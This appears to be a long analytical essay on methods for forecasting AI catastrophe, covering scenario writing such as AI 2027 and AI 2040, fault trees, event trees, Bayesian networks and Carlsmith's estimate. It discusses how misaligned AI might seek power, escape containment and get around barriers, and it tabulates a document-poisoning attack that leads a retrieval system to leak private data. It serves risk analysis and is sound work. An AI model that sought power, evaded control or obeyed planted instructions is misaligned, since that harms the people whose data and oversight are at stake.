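Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their best guess and say they aim for predictive accuracy, but they also say it depicts "one of many possible futures". These statements are compatible because even the most likely path through many branch points is improbable. Readers can still judge a path by how close it comes to what happens, and Kokotajlo and colleagues invite them to do so. They wanted people to be able to see years later who had been right, and they planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

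This makes *AI 2027* both a scenario and a forecast, and readers took the year in the title as the forecast. On 22 November 2025 the authors clarified that they did not know when anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When they published, 2027 was their mode, the year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing, were somewhat later.

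The mode and median differ when a long tail of later dates is possible. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is an 84% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027. A story needs a date for the event, and the mode is a defensible choice, but it is hard to explain that choice in a title.

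### What the authors' grading can show

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It concluded that progress on the quantities it could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. One of these quantities was the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best published scores that August were about 75%.

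At 65% of the scenario's pace, events that take 13 months in the story would take 20. The vote comes 30 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025, so at that pace it would come after about 46 months, in February 2029. This is only a rough estimate, because AI speeds up its own development in the story, so an early delay could grow or shrink. A change of pace can also change the order of events. Here, the vote would come after a new US president takes office in January 2029, so different officials would probably sit on the committee.

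Events can also match the story's pace but not its sequence. Suppose that by October 2027 AI speeds up research as much as in the story, but three American companies are equally advanced, outside testers find the first signs of misalignment, and no government official takes part in the decision. Someone who graded only the measurements would judge the scenario accurate, even though the vote that its endings depend on could not take place.

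The grades for the 2025 predictions are also not evidence for one ending over the other, since the endings share everything up to the vote. They are not evidence for *AI 2027* over a rival scenario that extended the same trends to a different conclusion, either. The authors also graded their own predictions, which matters most for the qualitative ones, where a sympathetic reader can find a match more easily.

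Graders could test the order of events separately. Before the period begins, they could list five events from the story, such as the theft of an AI model or a government takeover of computing power. Afterwards, they could count how many of the ten possible pairs happened in the predicted order. A random order would get five pairs right on average. The graders would still have to check the causes, because one event can come before another without leading to it.

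In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario that ran to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that it got many things wrong, but he foresaw sweeping controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and AI systems that reason step by step. This record is evidence that he is good at judging where the technology is going, but it is weaker evidence that he can predict how a divided committee would vote.

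### Testing a policy by writing it into a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses the same way of writing to test policy proposals. Anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, with every actor already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. The writer then changes some assumptions and checks whether the policy still helps.

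For instance, a politician may propose to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, since workers displaced by earlier machines found new kinds of work. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, the retrained workers might become builders or carers. The writer then has to say how many such jobs there are, and how soon the same AI systems will design robots to do them. The AI Futures Project concludes that retraining would fail, but this assumes that AI can do the new jobs too. A reader who doubts that assumption now knows what to dispute.

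The group found a gap in its own plans this way. While writing a later scenario, its members wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a system that could outperform the best programmers. They realised that a reliable agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that the other side was keeping to it, and that much of this technology did not yet exist. So they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, and they also changed what they recommend governments do now.

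A grid with "international agreement" on one axis would not have revealed this problem, because it would have taken the agreement as given. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimates that the technology would take one or two years to prepare. For an agreement in 2029, work has to start by 2027 or 2028. A government that starts only when it wants a deal may be too late to take this branch.

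One reader objected to the equilibrium test, arguing that leaders often act from ego or whim and citing American tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project had partly anticipated this objection. It accepts that actors may be ignorant or fail to coordinate, but asks the writer to explain why whenever an actor passes up an advantage. This rule is reasonable for explaining inaction, but it does not help a writer foresee impulsive decisions, such as a president changing their mind because of an insult.

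Someone could also object that the test is unfair to modest policies. Making AI developers legally liable for harm does nothing to resolve OpenBrain's dilemma over Agent-4, but its supporters may only want it to prevent some smaller accidents. The AI Futures Project agrees that a policy can be worth having without changing the ending. It suggests that supporters look for a story in which the policy makes a difference, then ask how likely that story is and how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to reach it.

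Passing the test is not enough to justify a policy. The group also concedes that scenarios have several drawbacks. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writers can become more confident while staying confused about the parts they skipped. Readers cannot tell which details the author is sure of, because a sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" does not fit easily into a story. The group thinks the biggest risk may be that people become too attached to one scenario, so it recommends policies that would also work in many others.

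### A plan written as a scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, tries to apply this test to the group's own proposals. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and AI companies publish their research. AI systems improve under a shared limit until they match the best human experts in the mid-2030s. The two countries then keep them at that level while researchers work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, instead of in 2030 as it would have without the agreement.

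The group calls Plan A primarily a recommendation. It does not expect governments to carry out the plan, but it predicts what would follow if they did. Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explains that the authors simply assume America chooses wisely, while every other country has to behave believably and cheats when that serves its interests. The result is a projection, so if the two countries sign the deal and it collapses within a year, that will count against the authors.

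According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Together, these figures give a roughly 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe. A forecaster with those numbers would not choose this as the main story, but a planner might if every alternative looked worse.

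Readers can easily miss the difference. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 at the time of his July 2026 interview, but Twyman, in *The Good News*, took 2040 as the group's new date for the great change and counted a thirteen-year delay since the first scenario.

Plan A has four alternatives, called B, C, D and S. Antoine Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* lists the five choices as racing, sabotage, slowdown, shutdown or a deal. Plan A is the deal, and Plan S is the shutdown, which would halt all frontier progress for at least several years. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026) includes a call from one of its authors for equally detailed scenarios of rival plans. One is a treaty to limit countries' stocks of AI chips, and another is a single international project that stays well ahead of all others. In a third, the United States would regulate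 its own companies first and seek a deal later. Kokotajlo had come to favour regulating first by the end of July, less than three weeks after publication.

*AI 2040* also has branches within Plan A, including one in which China secretly tries to build its own advanced AI. Alexander reports that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts such a project's chance of success below 10% and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader replied that China would gain by signing the deal and cheating, whatever the outcome, because the deal would slow America down. But China would get that benefit by signing honestly too, so the objection explains why China might sign without settling whether a small chance of winning would be worth the risk of being caught.

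Larsen describes a more serious weakness, which the critic Tom Davidson found. Under Plan A, the world keeps building data centres but limits how they are used. If the agreement collapses, companies could immediately turn all that extra computing power to AI research, and the race would be faster than before. Kokotajlo answers that the new data centres should be destroyed if the deal breaks down. However, a government that leaves the deal has a strong reason to protect its own, so his proposal depends on a credible threat from the other side. Larsen suggests writing a version that limits computing power instead. His team estimates that cutting the computing power available for research tenfold would make the fastest phase of AI progress about six times slower.

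Another reader pointed to a missing branch, asking in a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post why the US government never takes over the AI companies. The government has legal powers it could use, the companies are unpopular, and the scenario's own presidential candidates compete to propose increasingly dramatic measures.

### Letting other people choose

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. A role-played exercise gets around this by giving each decision to a different person. An author whose plot needs China to sign a treaty will find reasons for it to sign, but someone playing the Chinese leader is free to refuse.

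In Intelligence Rising, a game Shahar Avin and others designed, teams play governments and AI companies. Over several rounds, they invest in research, negotiate in public or in secret, and respond to one another, while facilitators work out the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games. Players often made international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

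The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise is closer to *AI 2027*. Participants take roles such as the president, the head of the leading AI company or the AI systems themselves. The group says the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium because the players pursue the goals of their roles. Someone playing a presidential candidate might well have thought of seizing the AI companies.

These exercises are better for finding branches than for estimating how likely each one is. If 15 of 25 games end in disaster, that doesn't mean the real chance of disaster is 60%, because the same organisers usually set the starting conditions, many players come from the same small field, and nobody loses a real company or country by taking a risk. The rules can also determine the result. If facilitators assume that safety research always takes longer than the leader can afford to wait, that assumption alone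 will make cooperation look essential in every game.

### Changing one assumption at a time

No player can decide how difficult alignment is. The storyline method from climate science is more useful for uncertainties about how the world works, such as this one. Shepherd and colleagues' account of the Swiss flood was one such storyline, with no probability attached. Scientists can also change one assumption in a storyline and trace the events again.

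Climate scientists might take the winds and pressure patterns of a real flood as given and rerun a weather model with warmer air, which can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming. They can then estimate how much heavier the rain would have been in the same weather pattern, but not how often the pattern will recur. Critics object that if warming makes the pattern rarer, such floods could become less common even as each one becomes worse. Defenders reply that scientists understand the effect of heat on moisture much better than its effect on winds, so a single probability would obscure the solid finding by combining it with the doubtful one.

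The method can also produce branches. Zappa and Shepherd (2017) traced much of the disagreement among climate models about future European winters to two factors, the warming of the upper air over the tropics and the strength of the winds that circle the Arctic high in the atmosphere. They combined a stronger and a weaker response for each factor to get four storylines. The result resembles a planner's grid, except that its axes came from an analysis of which uncertainties made the models' results differ.

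By this standard, the two endings of *AI 2027* are a poor comparison. The vote changes, but so does the success of the later alignment work, and readers cannot tell how much of the difference each one causes. Four short versions would separate them:

| | Alignment takes months | Alignment takes years |
|---|---|---|
| The committee carries on | Catastrophe, though a pause would have prevented it | Catastrophe |
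| The committee slows down | The hopeful ending | A rival catches up, unless it slows down too |

The vote decides the outcome in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column it mainly gains time. The outcome then depends on whether anyone can get the rival to stop. Someone who thinks alignment will take years should therefore care less about the committee and more about an agreement with China. *AI 2040* makes roughly this shift from *AI 2027*.

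Climate scientists can rerun a model based on well-tested physics, but someone writing an AI scenario can rerun only a chain of judgements, and may unconsciously adjust the later ones to reach the expected result. Role-play partly protects against this, so the two methods work best together. An author can use storylines to find the assumptions that matter most, then have separate players make the decisions under each one.

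### Which details matter

Larsen argues that most plans for advanced AI are abstract because their authors want them to fit many possible futures, and that this abstraction makes the plans' difficulties hard to see. The missing verification technology supports his argument, because an author who had to write only "the two countries reach a verified agreement" could have left the technology out without noticing.

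Critics can answer that most details in a long scenario don't serve this purpose. Readers may dispute the name of the company, the month of the vote or the score on a software test, and someone who refutes one of these may think the whole argument has failed. Vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. For a reader who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is, these drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits, because one path cannot show how many others lead to the same outcome.

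Detail can help someone test a plan if the author marks which details the conclusion needs. Larsen does this for one part of *AI 2040*, in which the countries quickly become confident that nobody can steal their AI models and resume development in January 2030. He says the date does not matter, because they could stay paused for longer, but the plan does need them to agree eventually on whether theft is possible. To find a flaw in this part of the plan, a critic would therefore have to show that the countries could never agree, not just that January 2030 is too early.

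## Mapping several routes to the same catastrophe

A detailed scenario follows one pathway at a time, but safety engineers draw tree diagrams that show many at once. Nuclear regulators and space agencies have used these diagrams for decades, and some researchers now apply them to advanced AI.

### Working backward and forward

A fault tree starts with a harm, known as the top event, and works backward to its causes. The analyst writes the possible causes underneath and joins them with gates. An AND gate means the event above it requires all of the events below it, and an OR gate means any one is enough. A house fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, so the top gate is an AND. The heat could come from a cigarette, a heater or a faulty wire, so the gate below it is an OR.

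An event tree instead works forward from a first event, such as a burst pipe in a nuclear reactor, and splits at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of reaching its end.

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the harm, with every event in it necessary to the combination. The house fire has three such sets, each combining fuel and oxygen with a different ignition source: a cigarette, a heater, or a faulty wire. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* classes these sets as the qualitative result of the method because analysts can find them without knowing any probabilities.

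Cut sets also help separate contingent outcomes from robust ones. Fuel and oxygen belong to all three sets, so removing either prevents the fire no matter how it would have started. Removing the cigarette leaves two other ways for the fire to start.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of both kinds of tree to the Reactor Safety Study, which American nuclear regulators published in 1975. NASA was slower to adopt them. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that the agency avoided similar calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

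### The pause case in numbers

Suppose that in the invented case, a catastrophe follows if a developer goes ahead with a misaligned system and no outside body can stop the deployment. The chance is 0.2 that the leader goes ahead with such a system, 0.1 that a follower does, and 0.3 that no outside body can stop a deployment.

The two developers sit below an OR gate, and an AND gate joins that to the lack of an outside body. There are two minimal cut sets, one for each developer, and both include the lack of an outside body. If the three events are independent, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the chance of catastrophe is

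0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084.

Simply adding the two cut sets would give 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, which counts the cases where both developers go ahead twice.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 0.084 |
| Halve the follower's chance of going ahead | 0.072 |
| Halve the leader's chance of going ahead | 0.057 |
| Halve the chance that no outside body can stop a deployment | 0.042 |
| The leader never goes ahead with a misaligned system | 0.030 |

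Halving the probability of the shared condition halves the total probability because every route needs that condition, whereas halving the leader's chance affects only one route. The shared condition is not necessarily the better place to focus effort, since creating an outside body with real power may be much harder than improving one company's tests.

The leader's choices matter less as more followers join. With five followers, each with a 0.1 chance of going ahead, the total probability rises to 0.158, and halving the leader's chance lowers it only to 0.141. With twenty followers, the total is 0.271. It can't exceed 0.3, the probability of the shared condition, however many followers there are.

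An event tree can show where the leader's 0.2 comes from. Suppose the leader's new system has a 0.4 chance of being misaligned. If it is, the tests reveal the fault three times in four, and the board then pauses two times in three. From a misaligned system, there are five ways things can go:

| Tests | Board | Outside body | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the fault | Pauses | Has nothing to stop | 0.500 |
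| Reveal the fault | Carries on | Stops the deployment | 0.175 |
| Reveal the fault | Carries on | Cannot stop it | 0.075 |
| Miss the fault | Sees no reason to pause | Stops the deployment | 0.175 |
| Miss the fault | Sees no reason to pause | Cannot stop it | 0.075 |

The leader goes ahead in half of these cases, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In half of the cases where it goes ahead, the tests have missed the fault, so a board that always paused on bad results would only halve the leader's chance and bring the total risk down to 0.057. Reducing the risk further at this company would require better tests or building fewer misaligned systems.

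### An early tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, made an early attempt to draw such a tree for AI. Their top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has taken control from humanity. The process begins with a "seed AI", a system that can repeatedly improve its own software or hardware. Six conditions must all hold:

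1. It is possible for a seed AI to become superintelligent.
2. People create one.
3. Containment fails, so the system gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The system does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Several of these conditions can be met in many ways. For example, people might create a seed AI by designing a new kind of system or by copying a human brain. Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model, and running the model. The tree also has "other" entries for routes that nobody has identified.

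Barrett and Baum then add decisions that could change the odds, such as setting up boards to review risky research. They connect these boards to each kind of seed AI separately, because a board might easily stop a large, dedicated project but miss a system emerging from networks that people already use.

Barrett and Baum were unsure about some of the gates. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before launch: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the system improves, openness to correction, and a catch-all for other measures. If any one of these would be enough, all four must fail for this stage to fail, and the gate is an AND. If developers need all four, a single failure is enough, and the gate is an OR. Barrett and Baum label the gate "AND/OR?".

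The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than any of the probabilities. If each of the four measures has an independent 50% chance of failing, this stage fails about 6% of the time with an AND gate and about 94% of the time with an OR gate. Even careful authors can confuse the two. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the finished superintelligence escapes control, which means both barriers must hold. But they restate this as requiring both failures, which would mean that one barrier is enough.

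The model assigns no probabilities, and each event either happens or does not. Blocking any one of its six conditions would be enough to prevent catastrophe, but only the kind of catastrophe in the tree. Barrett and Baum exclude disasters that need no self-improving system, and they assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. Chin, by contrast, maps gradual loss of control as a separate risk, alongside sudden loss of control.

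### Tracing a pathway through an AI system

Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a power station, whose generators and circuit breakers have known failure rates. An AI model does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and a capable one may get around a safeguard in a way the safeguard's designers never considered.

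Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to adapt the method to these conditions. They use broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as factors of ten, instead of exact probabilities. They also divide each pathway into six elements. One of their examples concerns an AI system that looks things up in a store of documents:

| Element | In the example |
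|---|---|
| Source aspect: a feature of the AI system | It can add outside documents to its store |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker can plant a document containing false data or hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation operator: how the risk spreads or changes | A later question leads the system to retrieve the document and act on it |
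| Hazard close to the harm | The system sends private data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect: the area of life that suffers | People's privacy and security |

Assessors trace pathways in both directions. Working forward from the ability to add documents, they might find the attack in the table, and an event tree could help them follow what happens next. Working backward from the leak with a fault tree, they might find other ways the same data could be exposed, such as a stolen password or an employee's mistake. An assessor who only worked forward from the document store would miss these other causes. Working only backward from harms people already fear could miss a new kind of harm that the system makes possible.

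Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so their method has assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms would become possible. They then consider combinations. For example, skill at reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network could together make a sophisticated attack possible, though no two of them would be enough.

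They look for harm from competence as well as from failure. A system might cause damage by misunderstanding an instruction or by carrying out a harmful one very well. Including competence is important because traditional engineering is mostly about parts that break.

This breadth means that each pathway gets less attention than it would in a specialised study. Wisakanto and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote that paper, which also reports that the field has no consensus on best practice. It would be more convincing if several independent teams assessed the same AI system and arrived at similar pathways and bands.

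### Separating the route from the endpoint

A fault tree needs a precise top event, and "AI destroys humanity" is not precise enough. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of people's influence over their future. They separate these endpoints from the routes to them, which may begin with a misaligned system, deliberate misuse, an organisation's mistakes or competitive pressure. The paper is an October 2026 preprint and may not have been peer reviewed.

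Evidence that a route could lead to serious harm does not necessarily show that it could lead to extinction or irreversible collapse. Someone might show that an AI failure could black out several countries. To argue that it could cause extinction, they would also have to explain why every scattered group of survivors would die. To argue that it could cause irreversible collapse, they would have to show that the survivors could never rebuild, not just that they would fail to do so within fifty years.

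Some routes do not pass through a disaster at all. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until they could no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore split the total risk in two:

chance of an endpoint = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to an endpoint) + chance of an endpoint without a catastrophe.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and one catastrophe in five leads to one of the three endpoints. The chance of reaching an endpoint through a catastrophe is then 2%. If gradual loss of influence adds another 3%, the total is 5%, and an analyst who studied only catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

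Measures of recovery can mislead too. Suppose that 10 out of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and that people recover in eight of those 10. A new safeguard prevents five of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the unrecoverable ones. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe falls from 80% to 75%, even though the number of unrecoverable catastrophes has halved.

The invented case would need a separate tree for each endpoint. An outside body that can stop deployments might prevent a sudden disaster, but it would do much less to prevent a permanent loss of human influence if people came to depend on systems that had passed every test.

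Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and they stress that they are not using the standard engineering form of failure-mode analysis, in which analysts score each failure. Their formula for combining the routes is a placeholder with no values. Readers can use the paper to check whether an argument has skipped a step, but not to learn which route is most likely or which safeguard would reduce the risk most.

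### Predicting the endpoint without the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will happen. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but they do not claim to know how.

Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of the book's examples. It is safe to predict that a person will not win the lottery, even though nobody can say which numbers they will choose or which will come up. Similarly, an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though nobody can say where each molecule will go.

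The book also contains a detailed story of a catastrophe. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that any such story becomes very unlikely after only a few choices. They argue that the outcome can still be predictable because many paths lead to it. They say they mentioned alternatives in the story where they could to make this clear. Another page, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, compares superhuman AI to the chess program Stockfish. A person playing Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

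In a fault tree, this is an OR gate with many events below it. At least one of them is almost certain to happen even if each is unlikely, as the twenty followers in the pause case showed. But those routes shared a condition that kept the total probability below 0.3, and the routes in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument may also share a condition that could fail.

All of the chess program Stockfish's winning lines require that it is trying to win and that its opponent can't switch off the computer. If it were programmed to lose, it would lose just as reliably and by just as many routes. The routes to an AI catastrophe share at least three conditions. Someone has to build a superhuman system, the system has to pursue something incompatible with human survival, and people have to be unable to stop it.

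Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that the first of these could fail. The title of their book begins with "if", and they want governments to ban the development of superhuman AI. They think extinction depends on whether anyone builds it, but doesn't depend much on the details once someone has.

On stopping the system, they would probably answer that its ability makes the routes interchangeable. They write that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". If people block one route, a system that plans better than they do can look for another, just as a skilled burglar checks every door and window. This reply is strong if the system is far more capable than its opponents and has room to act, but weaker if it is only slightly more capable or has few ways to affect the world.

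The chess comparison does not show what an AI would steer toward. On that question, Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately in the book that training gives an AI drives that its makers neither chose nor understand, and that very few of the possible drives would leave people alive. This is another claim that many routes lead to one result. But counting possible drives does not show how likely each one is, because training does not pick among them at random. The dispute is therefore mostly about how well training can select for the drives that developers want.

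Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and traces its weakness to a few open questions. If every route depends on the answers to those questions, adding more routes will not make the conclusion more secure.

Critics can also ask for predictions about what should happen before the catastrophe. Someone who expects Stockfish to win a chess game can predict that it will probably be ahead by the thirtieth move. A comparable prediction for AI would be that as systems become more capable, they get around a growing share of the barriers testers set, including new ones. A falling share would count against the claim that ability makes the routes interchangeable.

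### What trees handle badly

An omitted route can change the priorities as well as the total. Suppose that in the pause case there is also a 0.05 chance that thieves steal a misaligned system and run it in secret, where no outside body could stop it. The total rises from 0.084 to about 0.13. Because the outside body cannot block this route, halving the chance that it is missing now reduces the total by less than a third, to about 0.09. With an "other" entry in the tree, the analyst would have remembered that a route might be missing, but would not have known whether it bypassed the main safeguard.

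Another weakness of ordinary fault trees is that they leave out when events happen. If an outside body first gains the power to stop deployments in 2029, it can't stop one in 2028, but a tree that records only whether such a body exists will count it as a safeguard. Engineers have developed "dynamic" fault trees, with gates that depend on the order of events, but these require the analyst to estimate when each event will happen as well as how likely it is.

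Trees also have no loops, so they cannot show an effect that strengthens its own cause. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a communications failure that hinders emergency teams, which delays repairs and makes the failure worse. An analyst can draw each round of the loop as a new set of branches, but the tree soon becomes too large to read.

One alternative method, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from control instead of failure. She observed that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts diagram who controls whom and what information each controller receives. They then ask how each instruction could be dangerous if nobody gives it, if someone gives it at the wrong moment, or if it ends too soon. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to AI, using cases in which AI was one component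 of a larger control system.

In the pause case, the analyst would look at the order to pause. The board might never give it because managers had softened the test results, might give it after customers had already started using the system, or might lift the pause before the staff had found the fault. This kind of analysis covers late and short pauses, which the fault tree left out. But it does not produce a figure like 0.084, so comparing two safeguards by how much they reduce the risk still requires probabilities.

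## Probabilities for branches, and choosing plans without them

To work out how likely a pathway is, an analyst has to know how likely each step is and how the steps depend on one another. Suppose a disaster would require three failures: an AI developer cuts its tests short, its board ignores a warning, and the regulator does not step in. Each failure has a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

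But the failures may share a cause, such as an intense race between countries. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race, and that each failure has a 50% chance if there is one and a 10% chance if there is not. Each failure still has an overall chance of 30%, but the chance of all three is now

0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.063,

or 6.3%, more than twice the earlier figure.

A shared cause instead lowers the chance of a disaster that any one of the three events could bring about. The chance of at least one event happening is about 66% if they are independent but 57% with the race as a common cause, because they then happen together more often. An analyst who overlooks a shared cause will therefore underestimate the probability of a disaster that needs several safeguards to fail, and overestimate the probability of one that any of several events could bring about.

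### How a Bayesian network represents dependence

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In the example, arrows run from the race to each of the three failures. A complete list of probabilities for four yes-or-no variables would need 15 separate numbers, but this network needs seven: one for the race and two for each failure.

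The network needs fewer numbers because it assumes that, once we know whether there is a race, learning about one failure gives no further information about the others. If short tests also leave the board with less evidence, this assumption is wrong, and the diagram needs an arrow from the tests to the board.

Evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. If the developer cuts its tests short, the chance of a race rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance that the board will ignore a warning rises from 30% to 43%. If the board does ignore one, the chance that the regulator will not step in rises to 48%.

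When the arrows represent causes, analysts can also distinguish between observing something and making it happen. If a developer chooses to test thoroughly, that is some evidence that there is no race, and the chance of both other failures falls from 13% to about 10%. If a law forces the developer to test thoroughly, the testing is not evidence about the race, and the chance stays at 13%. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, later worked out general rules for this kind of calculation.

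Large networks are hard to fill in. A node with ten yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs a table covering 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues, who reported in September 2026 on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Most current AI risk models treat their quantities as independent. Jackson and colleagues call this assumption "rarely justified", since an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But they warn that estimates of how quantities are related can be too uncertain to be worth including.

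### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made one of the best-known attempts to multiply out an argument about AI risk. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in 2021, concerns one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems gain power that nobody meant them to have. He gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier premises were true:

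| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
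| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to estimates of this form and calls the mistake behind them the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to put any step above 90% or so, so each extra step lowers the total. They also forget that later steps often become more likely once the early ones happen. In one of his examples, from August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, and so a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination. One result cannot prove that 2% was wrong, but Trump's popularity with Republican voters affected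 every stage, so surviving the first few was good evidence that he would survive the rest.

Carlsmith can reply that his probabilities are explicitly conditional, so he can multiply them without assuming the premises are independent. The 5% also covers only one route, and he says there are many other ways to be worried about AI. The method allows anyone who thinks a premise deserves 95% to give it that number.

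This answers the objection to the arithmetic, but people may still give biased answers. A reader can check how much that matters by changing the figures. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points takes the product to 12%, and lowering each by ten takes it to 2%. People can also try the reverse calculation, listing the steps that would have to go well for humanity to keep control and multiplying their probabilities. If the chance of a good outcome also comes out very low, the way they divided up the argument is probably affecting their answers.

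There is no single correct way to divide the argument into premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes claims closely related to Carlsmith's, but it lists AI systems' awareness of their situation separately, while he includes it in his first premise. Either list can help locate a disagreement. Two people who put the total probability at 1% and 30% may find that they differ only on how hard alignment is, and can then look for evidence on that.

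### Finding the questions that would change people's minds

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to choose which evidence to look for. They worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more useful. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network that ends in one distant outcome and contains earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The outcome in this study was that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. They chose the questions in four stages:

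1. *Interviews.* They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. Each person estimated the chance of extinction, then usually described a path of increasingly strong warning signs. The signs had to be at least 10% likely.
2. *Writing.* A team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact conditions for a yes or no.
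3. *Filtering.* Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and colleagues who knew the worried experts' views ranked the questions on their behalf.
4. *Rating.* The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the remaining questions. They estimated how likely the event was and how far it would change their estimate of extinction. Eleven worried experts rated a few questions each.

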